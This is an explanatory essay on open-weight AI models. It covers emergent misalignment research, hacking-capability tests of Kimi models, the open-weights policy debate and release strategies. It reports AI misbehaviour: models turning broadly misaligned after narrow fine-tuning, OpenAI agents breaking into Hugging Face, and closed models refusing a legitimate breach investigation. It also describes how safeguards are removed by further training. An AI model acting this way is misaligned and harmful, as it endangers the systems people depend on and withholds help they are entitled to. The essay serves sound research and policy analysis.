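| January 2026 | The effect also occurs in a model that had no training as a chat assistant | Weights |
| May 2026 | Only 2 of 12 open models consistently show the effect after training on insecure code | Weights |
| August 2026 | Web stories about villains activate the patterns that cause it | Weights, with substitute training data |

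Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, worked at OpenAI and could look inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate patterns called features. Ideally, each feature is active for one recognisable theme, such as sarcasm. The team compared 2.1 million features before and after the bad training and picked out 1,000 that had become more active. It then tested each one by adding it to the model's activity:

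new activity = old activity + strength × direction of the feature

A positive strength amplifies the feature, and a negative one suppresses it. Amplifying the feature that the team called a toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misbehave, while suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. For a model trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment.

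Outsiders couldn't repeat this experiment on GPT-4o, but they could try it on open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. The share of misaligned answers rose to between 17 and 35 percent. Amplifying a single feature in a well-behaved version of Google's Gemma 3 raised the share to 62 percent. Suppressing a single feature in a badly trained version of Gemma 2 lowered that model's share to about 1 percent.

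About a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected as promising could cause misalignment. Features picked at random almost never did, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model. Researchers outside OpenAI have therefore found support for its explanation in models that it didn't build.

### What researchers knew before review ended

*Nature* received Betley's article on 18 April 2025, accepted it on 19 November and published it on 14 January 2026, nearly 11 months after the preprint. The original paper had already appeared at ICML in 2025, so its main finding had passed one round of peer review.

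By the time *Nature* accepted the article, other researchers had produced emergent misalignment with bad advice on medicine, law, finance and extreme sports, and in models from several companies. OpenAI had published its findings on the "toxic persona" and the remedy. The *Nature* article cites this work and so gives a fuller account than the preprint could, but most of that account was already public.

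Researchers have disagreed about whether stopping training early can prevent the effect. In their *Nature* paper, Betley and colleagues saved a version of one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models every ten training steps. The model kept improving at the narrow task while its misalignment grew, so they concluded that stopping early would probably not help. Four months later, Schreiber and Goldstein reached the opposite conclusion. They compared saved versions of several open models and found that, on average, a model had learned 93 percent of the task before it became measurably misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping before it appeared would have kept at least 90 percent of the skill.

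The two teams studied different models and measured misalignment differently. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a version as safe if it was not significantly worse than one trained on secure code, so they could have missed a small rise in misalignment. Still, both teams could examine the intermediate versions because they had the weights. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't get intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they could only make it learn in much smaller steps, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and preserved almost all of the skill.

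Tests on open models also showed that the effect is less universal than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models trained on insecure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both runs. Those two have more than 200 billion parameters each, yet Vetter and colleagues saw clear misalignment in models with 7 to 27 billion.

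The training data probably explain much of this difference, because Vetter and colleagues used bad advice instead of bad code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that the format of the training examples can strongly affect the result even when their content stays the same. It also compared the internal changes that different bad datasets cause in Olmo, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. "Emergent misalignment" may therefore refer to more than one process, at least in Olmo.

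### What weights leave unexplained

Vetter and colleagues also looked for the source of the harmful features. The developers of the four models they studied haven't published the training data, so the team searched one million web documents from a public collection instead. The documents that most strongly activated the features were often stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power.

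The next test complicated that explanation, because fine-tuning models on these human-written documents did not reliably make them misaligned, while fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The form of the text, or something about how machines write, must therefore matter as well as the subject. The researchers also can't tell how many such stories were in the four models' original training data, or whether removing them would have made a difference.

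A team could run the same search on Olmo's actual training data. Researchers have already started using Olmo for this kind of work. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) fine-tuned it, along with a Llama and a Qwen model, on 24 datasets with matched good and bad answers.

Hidden training data can also make an experiment misleading. If a model's mathematics scores rise after researchers reward it for correct answers, the rewards may only have brought out answers it had already memorised. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which meaningless rewards raised open-weight models' scores as much as correct rewards did, and they name test questions in the training data as a cause. For their own experiments of this kind, they removed practice problems that overlapped with Olmo's earlier training data, which nobody can do reliably for a model whose training data is secret.

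Full openness doesn't make it affordable to repeat the training, however. The Allen Institute used 1,024 processors for about 56 days to produce its larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters. At $2 per processor-hour, that costs:

1,024 × 56 × 24 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

This leaves out most of the experiments that led to the final recipe. A university group is more likely to use the smaller data samples that the institute released for cheap experiments, or to start from a late checkpoint and change only the last stage of training.

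### Kimi K3 and the gap to closed models

Findings from open models are most useful if those models resemble the ones people worry about. Open models seemed to get much closer to that on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3. The company said the model rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and promised to release the weights by 27 July.

The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability before the weights came out. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the launch.

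ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks, using 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any program on the target, but the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

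In the other test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be from about 2 to 40 percent. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

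Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The two institutes tested the US models with safeguards switched off, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at hacking. The institutes established this without the weights, although the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed reported. Since then, anyone with enough processors has been able to check the result by running ExploitBench, which is public.

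The UK institute also measured the gap in months by comparing each leading open-weight model's release date with those of closed models that had performed about equally well. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks. The institute put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

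That estimate covers only hacking and was published before the institute had tested Kimi K3 on the same basis. It may slightly understate the open models' abilities, because the institute didn't tune its setup to maximize their performance. Other estimates differ. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was five months behind on the UK institute's short tasks, but in May CAISI had judged it about eight months behind the best US models, according to the newsletter of MINT Research. The newsletter also reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo, put the usual gap between open and closed models at three to six months.

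Even a lag of a few months can matter when closed models improve in jumps. In April 2026, the UK institute saw two of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it wouldn't predict whether open models would repeat them. Emergent misalignment also changes with ability. Betley and colleagues found it in about 20 percent of GPT-4o's answers but about 50 percent of its successor GPT-4.1's, so a researcher who had tested only a weaker model would have underestimated the problem.

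In practice, detailed research often lags much further than 4 to 7 months. The four models that Vetter and colleagues took apart in August 2026 date from 2024 and 2025, and the largest has 27 billion parameters. One reason is cost. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to MINT Research. If each takes up one byte, a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold only a small part of the model:

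2,800 gigabytes / 80 gigabytes = 35 processors

Just keeping the model loaded would cost about $1,700 a day at $2 per processor-hour, and training it further would take more memory. By contrast, Vetter and colleagues compressed their models to half a byte per parameter for fine-tuning, so the largest needed less than 14 gigabytes for its weights and would fit on one processor.

Outsiders can instead pay a hosting company to run a large open-weight model for them, which can be a cheap way to test its behavior. The UK institute estimated that one of its long hacking tests cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models it also tested. But a customer who only sends requests to a hosted model can't see its internal activity, so they have only the access listed in the table's API column. Few outsiders can afford the access they would need to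 study why a large model behaves as it does.

### How Hugging Face investigated the break-in

Open weights also proved useful outside research. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to sort through. It wanted AI agents to work out what the attackers had done, which passwords and keys they had reached, and which of their actions were decoys.

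Hugging Face's account largely supports the story that soon circulated, that closed models had rejected its requests and it had used a Chinese model instead. The company first tried leading commercial models through their APIs. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, and reported finishing in hours what would usually take days. Running the model itself also kept stolen passwords and attack code from leaving its systems.

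Hugging Face said in a later report that it had first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused "a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). So the closed models did not refuse everything, and the models behind the attack came from a different company, OpenAI.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other companies to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it. The company has a stake in the matter, since its business is built around sharing open models. But the problem it ran into is real, because a filter that checks only the text of a request can't determine who sent it or why.

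This was a single case, and Hugging Face didn't publish a comparison of how well different models handled the same records. A closed provider could have solved the problem by giving known security teams a version with fewer restrictions, but that takes time to arrange, and Hugging Face needed help during an attack. A smaller company might not have had the processors to run GLM-5.2 or the staff to set it up.

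### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July, eight days after Kimi K3's launch, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla, signed an open letter to US policymakers (NVIDIA, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). The letter doesn't mention China, but the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models at the time (Forlini, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign, but by 3 August more than 270 organisations had, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026).

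The signatories concede that a developer loses control of its weights after releasing them and that altered copies are hard to trace. They make three main arguments against restrictions.

The letter argues that a broad community can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards. Research on emergent misalignment supports much of this. Outsiders tested OpenAI's explanation on other companies' models, found that the effect was less common than it had seemed, and proposed ways to prevent it.

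The letter also compares open weights with open-source software, where transparency can make programs more secure, but this comparison is weaker. Programmers can usually read and rewrite the faulty lines in open-source code, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, and Vetter and colleagues had to do a good deal of work to find a single harmful feature. Software users also often get security updates automatically, whereas someone who has downloaded a model may never hear about a fix, and a person who wants to misuse it can ignore one.

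**Security.** The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models about as capable as the advanced AI that attackers use. Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that this is sometimes true. The signatories add that closed models are not automatically safe, since they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. OpenAI had shown this a few days earlier, when it admitted that its closed models had carried out the break-in. But releasing those models' weights would not have prevented the break-in, because the failure was in OpenAI's test environment and monitoring.

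The letter warns that if most people depend on a few closed models, those models become single points of failure and their owners gain too much control. For example, businesses that relied on Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had lost access in June, when the US government effectively forced both models off the market for a time. A business could have kept using an open model it had already downloaded.

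Open release spreads the use of a model more than the ability to build one. Only a few companies can train a model like Kimi K3, and outsiders who rely on these releases need those companies to keep making them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher and former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

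Nearly everyone in this debate has money at stake. Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that Nvidia sells the chips open models run on, so wider use of those models means more sales. Replit, which signed the letter and builds coding tools on other companies' models, would welcome cheaper ones. The letter also defends distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, called this the letter's one surprising note. Distillation benefits companies that build on existing models, but not those whose models are copied.

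OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. Two days before the letter, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI mostly sells closed models, so it could gain from restrictions on open ones. But the government had been closely involved in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Forlini suggests that the company may have feared more federal control over which models it can offer. OpenAI also publishes an open model.

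Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent company that did not join the letter. Critics accused the company of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. In Anthropic's reply on 27 July, chief executive Dario Amodei rejected a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control.

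Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. These measures could also hold back Anthropic's competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that such safety rules may mainly protect the largest companies from competition.

Anthropic and the signatories disagree mainly about who benefits most from a powerful open model. Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks biology may be the worst case because an attacker might be able to weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to develop. Amodei wants each model tested before release to settle the question. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that governments can do some of this testing in the days before a company publishes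 a model's weights. However, the two institutes had time and access for only a few tests, and Moonshot could have released the weights whatever they found.

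## Why might a model or method be held back?

A pre-release safety test matters only if a bad result can lead the developer to delay the release. The effect of a delay depends on whether the developer is holding back a method or a model's weights.

Releasing a model's weights gives people a working tool, which publishing the method does not. Readers of DeepSeek's January 2025 preprint learned how a reasoning model can be trained by trial and error, but to do it themselves they still needed a base model, thousands of suitable problems and a lot of computing power. Anyone with the hardware could download R1 and use it the same day without knowing how DeepSeek had made it.

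*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a "Goldilocks zone" of people skilled enough to use a publication but not skilled enough to have made the discovery themselves. A new scientific idea mainly helps strong research teams that hadn't quite reached it. Code helps less skilled teams, because experts could write their own from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

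Releasing weights is usually the more urgent concern, but publishing a more efficient training method can matter more in the long run because it also helps developers who do no safety testing.

### Why a release can't be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that had more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but the faulty copies would have kept working.

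Users can still share copies of a model after a website stops offering it. The developer can't see what people do with the model on their own machines, and has no account to close if someone uses it to commit a crime.

Safeguards are also much weaker once the weights are public. Users can leave out any filter that runs alongside the model, and they can train the model further until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can only try to make that training difficult and expensive.

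A developer that withholds weights by mistake can release them later, but it can't take back weights it released by mistake. That is a good reason to wait for a test that will finish in three weeks, but a weaker reason to wait indefinitely, because delay can also do permanent harm. While responding to a break-in, for example, Hugging Face needed a model that would analyse attack code, and one released a month later would have been little use.

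### When publication helps attackers more

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that true information will cause harm, or enable someone to cause it, if it spreads. Bostrom distinguished several kinds:

- **Data hazard:** Specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus.
- **Idea hazard:** A general idea is dangerous even without the details, because it tells others what to try.
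- **Attention hazard:** The information is already public, but pointing it out makes someone more likely to use it.

A model's weights resemble a data hazard, since they contain everything needed to run the model. A short announcement that some training method works could be an idea hazard. Attention hazards are difficult for safety researchers, because publishing a warning about a form of misuse also draws attention to it. Identifying an information hazard isn't enough to decide whether to publish, however, since a great deal of useful knowledge could help someone do harm.

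In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the longer term, openness about science and code could keep competitors close together, and a developer with rivals close behind has more reason to skip safety work that slows it down. He was more favorable to openness about safety techniques, although some of them also make models more useful.

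Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a particular publication helps attackers or defenders more. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have found the information anyway and whether they can use it. The benefit to defenders depends on whether the information is new to them, whether a defence exists, and how quickly it can reach everyone who needs it.

A researcher who finds a software flaw can tell the company that makes the program, which can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Publishing the flaw afterwards gives attackers little help and teaches other programmers what to avoid. AI researchers have often borrowed this argument to defend open publication.

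Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison often fails, because many uses of AI exploit human habits. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They relied on people trusting a familiar voice, and no software update can change that. Software that detects AI-generated material helps less than it might seem to. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, along with a detector. When they first screened Grover's articles with the detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect. An attacker with the same detector could do this too.

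Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will worsen misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They reached this view by comparing fields rather than counting attacks, and they did not consider any benefits of publishing beyond security.

Their argument applies less well to models that hack, which became a major concern in 2026. These models find ordinary software flaws, which companies can usually fix, so defenders gain a lot from using such a model first. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for this reason. But unlike a single published flaw, a hacking model can keep finding new flaws, and small organisations may not install the fixes in time.

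### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten developers have similar models, all of them want to do the right thing, and releasing the weights would in fact be harmful. Each developer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the release safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases its model is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

When anyone in a group can act alone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. For example, if ten developers independently decide whether to release a harmful model, and each judges correctly nine times out of ten, at least one will release it about two times out of three.

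Real developers' errors are probably correlated, because they use many of the same tests and read the same papers. Suppose half of each developer's errors come from a shared mistake, such as a flawed test, that misleads all ten at once. The shared mistake occurs 5 percent of the time. In the other 95 percent of cases, each developer has an independent error rate of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3 percent, which keeps its overall rate at 10 percent. The chance of at least one release is then:

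0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.947¹⁰) ≈ 0.45

If the ten developers always make the same mistakes, the chance falls to 10 percent, the same as for a single developer.

| Developers' errors | Chance that at least one releases | Chance that most judge the release safe |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | Less than 0.1% |
| Half shared | 45% | 5% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the others' judgment before acting alone. The last column shows the results of a simple version of this, in which the developers release only if at least six of them judge it safe. Majority voting nearly eliminates independent errors but can't catch a mistake that everyone shares. Correlation between the developers' errors makes the curse milder, but it also makes voting less effective.

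The same arithmetic can also be an argument against withholding. Suppose a release would be beneficial, but any of the ten developers can block it. If each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, they will block it 65 percent of the time. The example also assumes that the developers care only about the public good. Real companies may earn money or prestige from a release, so their errors could favor releasing.

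### Compared with what?

These arguments show how a release could do harm, but not how much it adds to the harm people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose measuring marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. Their framework has six steps. One of their examples is the use of AI to search for software flaws:

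1. Identify the threat. Lone hackers, criminal groups or governments use an open model to find flaws they can exploit.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws, and they need only one that works.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies use the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
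4. Look for evidence of added risk. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model this way. Closed models are easier to monitor, but their developers may not be able to tell an attacker from a security researcher.
5. Consider new defences. Defenders can use AI as well, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. State the assumptions. Defenders must keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models must not greatly shift the balance toward attackers.

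Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but that conclusion has held up less well than the framework. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could get about halfway through a simulated attack on a company network, so the last assumption is much less secure than it was in 2024. The fourth step still requires evidence that criminals have used the model successfully, and success in a test doesn't provide that.

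Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped at least part of it. Several showed that a model could do something harmful but didn't compare it with a web search or other existing tools. On their own, the studies didn't show that open models had increased the risk of misuse, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

The framework doesn't weigh a model's risks against its benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also doesn't specify which existing model to compare a new one with. A new model may add little to what a closed model can do, but the closed model's developer can still cut off a customer who misuses it.

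### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI estimated marginal risk before it released gpt-oss. Developers of open models had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, which shows little about what a model can do after someone alters it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, instead trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

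They first trained the model to stop refusing. It then complied with nearly every unsafe request, with no loss of general ability. They then trained versions for biology and for hacking, and compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3.

The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. On OpenAI's internal tests, at least one existing open model usually matched the ordinary version of gpt-oss or came close.

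The version given extra training in hacking never outperformed o3. On simulated networks, all the models failed every task unless they received hints. The extra training hardly helped because the models mostly failed for more general reasons, such as managing their time badly or giving up too soon.

Under OpenAI's internal threshold, a model has "High" biological capability if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the company's safety advisers' conclusion that even the versions altered for a safety study fell short of "High" in both biology and hacking. OpenAI then released the ordinary model but withheld the most dangerous parts of the study by keeping the altered weights private and describing the training only in outline.

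The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added in biology, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same harmful training. Other limits may have led them to underestimate the risk. They used fairly small datasets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI was also assessing a model it wanted to release, although it brought in outside testers and reviewers.

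Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of small steps can add up. Suppose each new open model is 3 percent more capable than the last on some dangerous task, and each developer considers that negligible. After 24 releases the capability has doubled:

1.03²⁴ ≈ 2.03

Every release would pass a test of marginal risk, so developers also need a limit on absolute risk, which doesn't change when a competitor releases something.

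### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to keep a model from learning the most dangerous material instead of withholding the whole model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. One version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. In another, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

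The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered model on tests of the dangerous topics and equally well on unrelated tests. Other safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, but filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

The protection disappeared when the researchers put the information in the model's prompt, as a search tool might. A second safeguard helped, but no combination they tested withstood both further training and supplied information. Casper and colleagues add that thousands of steps of training can still be cheap, so an attacker's main obstacle may be finding suitable text. The models were also small. Even the unfiltered one answered only about half of the four-option test questions correctly, and larger models may infer more from harmless documents.

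OpenAI got less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It roughly halved several sets of biology-related training data, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Less thorough filtering may explain the difference, since a model can still learn a subject from half the documents.

Hacking is harder to filter out of a model than knowledge of viruses, because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot tried to filter it out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which launched in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had found that the model became better at hacking as its training expanded, even though nobody had set out to teach it that. Moonshot removed security-related material from two later stages of training and kept the general programming tasks.

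It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
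| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The cuts removed 9.5 of the 57.2 points the new model would otherwise have gained over its predecessor, or about a sixth. One likely reason they didn't remove more is that Moonshot started late. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot's Kimi blog, so it inherited whatever hacking knowledge K3 already contained. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training their models from scratch.

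The small reduction did lower marginal risk. Without it, the model would have beaten V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, but the released version scored lower. Moonshot said it didn't want its open model to extend what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that defenders could use the model to check old code that rarely gets a security review.

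Moonshot published the released model's weights in November, so outsiders can test that version but not the uncut one. On 8 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that K3.1 Pro had matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. The institute called it the first open-weight model to reach that level. Moonshot's own test had put it behind another open model, but that test measured the ability to exploit one known flaw, which is only part of attacking a whole network. A developer that relies on a single test could therefore conclude that a release adds nothing even when it sets a new record.

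### Misuse so far

The clearest evidence of harm from open models concerns images. Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to nonconsensual sexual images of real people and found considerable marginal risk. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but someone can train an open image model to depict a particular person and share the model, so that others can make the images with little skill. Developers of closed image models can at least block such requests.

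Offenders also use open models to make images of child sexual abuse. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material. The charity found that offenders prefer these models because they run offline, with little chance of moderation or detection.

In the same talk, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had altered to remove their safeguards. Such models are therefore easy to get, but the count doesn't measure how much harm they do, since some people may want them for fiction or security work.

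Closed models are misused too. Wallace and colleagues cite reports of attackers using language models to write deceptive emails and code that exploits software flaws. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic's safeguards did not prevent the attacks, but the company could ban the accounts and notify the victims once it noticed.

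Counting such reports can't show which kind of model people misuse more. Developers find misuse of closed models in their own records, whereas nobody keeps central records of what people do with downloaded weights.

### What developers can't yet do

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer. They also checked what developers had reported about safeguards for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025, each from a different organisation.

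| Area | Unsolved problems | An example | Developers that mention such work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Removing hacking skills without harming defensive ones | 6 of 10 |
| Making models resist alteration | 3 | Stopping a model from using harmful information it looks up | 0 of 10 |
| Testing altered models | 4 | Choosing which alterations to test | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing models in stages | 3 | Keeping part of a model private without slowing it down | 0 of 10 |
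| Tracing models after release | 3 | Marking a model so that the mark survives further training | 0 of 10 |

OpenAI was the only developer that reported testing altered versions, which it did for gpt-oss. Developers may have done work they didn't report, and a mention can be as short as one sentence. But someone deciding whether to use or regulate these models would have found almost no evidence about how they behave after alteration, which is the main way their risks differ from those of closed models.

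Casper and colleagues suggest that companies have little incentive to do this research because it costs money and a determined user can eventually defeat the result. They don't conclude that developers should stop releasing weights, and they warn that keeping some models closed could hinder science or concentrate power.

### Safety as an excuse

A company that wants to keep a method from its competitors can justify withholding it by calling it dangerous. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for leaving details out of its GPT-4 report, and outsiders couldn't tell how much each had mattered.

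One sign of whether a company is withholding information to prevent misuse is how useful that information would be to an attacker. A detailed recipe for improving a model's hacking could clearly help one. But companies also leave out how much a model's training data overlaps with its test questions, which would not help an attacker. Another sign is whether the company shows the sensitive material to independent experts in confidence, since a company concerned only about misuse has little reason to refuse.

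Secrecy can also make AI less safe. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that open research lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on, which outsiders need to know to hold the laboratories accountable. OpenAI made a reasonable compromise with its gpt-oss study by publishing the results and limitations but not the altered model.

### Does withholding only delay rivals?

Critics of withholding also argue that someone else will soon release the same thing. The short gap that the UK institute measured for hacking supports this argument, and K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Claude Mythos 5.

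Methods can spread just as fast. Suppose five other teams are working on the same problem, and each has a 5 percent chance of solving it in any given month. The chance that at least one succeeds in a month is:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

On average, a company that keeps its solution secret would then stay ahead for a little over four months.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that researchers may as well publish because someone else will. If every researcher assumes this, someone always will, so they suggest asking which rule the whole field should follow. That works best when most of the field is willing to follow the rule. For example, if Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro private, attackers could still have downloaded DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test. Still, a few months' delay most affects less capable attackers, who may depend entirely on what others release, whereas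 state-backed hackers could build their own tools.

The value of a delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. Software companies can fix many flaws in five months if someone uses the closed model to find and report them. Amodei argued that defences against an engineered virus could take years, so withholding would have to keep the ability to engineer one out of open models for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues hoped to do this by filtering the training data.

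## What lies between full release and secrecy?

A developer that wants to give defenders time can release a model in steps, let chosen users work with it first, or warn the people a discovery affects before telling everyone else. How well outsiders can check the developer's claims depends on who gets early access and what they may publish.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI made the best-known attempt at staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt for several fluent paragraphs. On 14 February it published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news and spam or to impersonate others online. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November.

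Between the steps, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and gave several research groups early access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of articles written by the three largest versions. The average scores were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, so the last step made little difference to credibility. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

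That report is weak evidence of safety, because nobody can see what people do with downloaded weights, and the public had only received the smaller versions. The credibility scores are more useful because they measured how much credibility each step added.

Critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. Anima Anandkumar, an AI researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused it of spreading fear while preventing others from reproducing its work. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI therefore achieved little by withholding the original for another two months.

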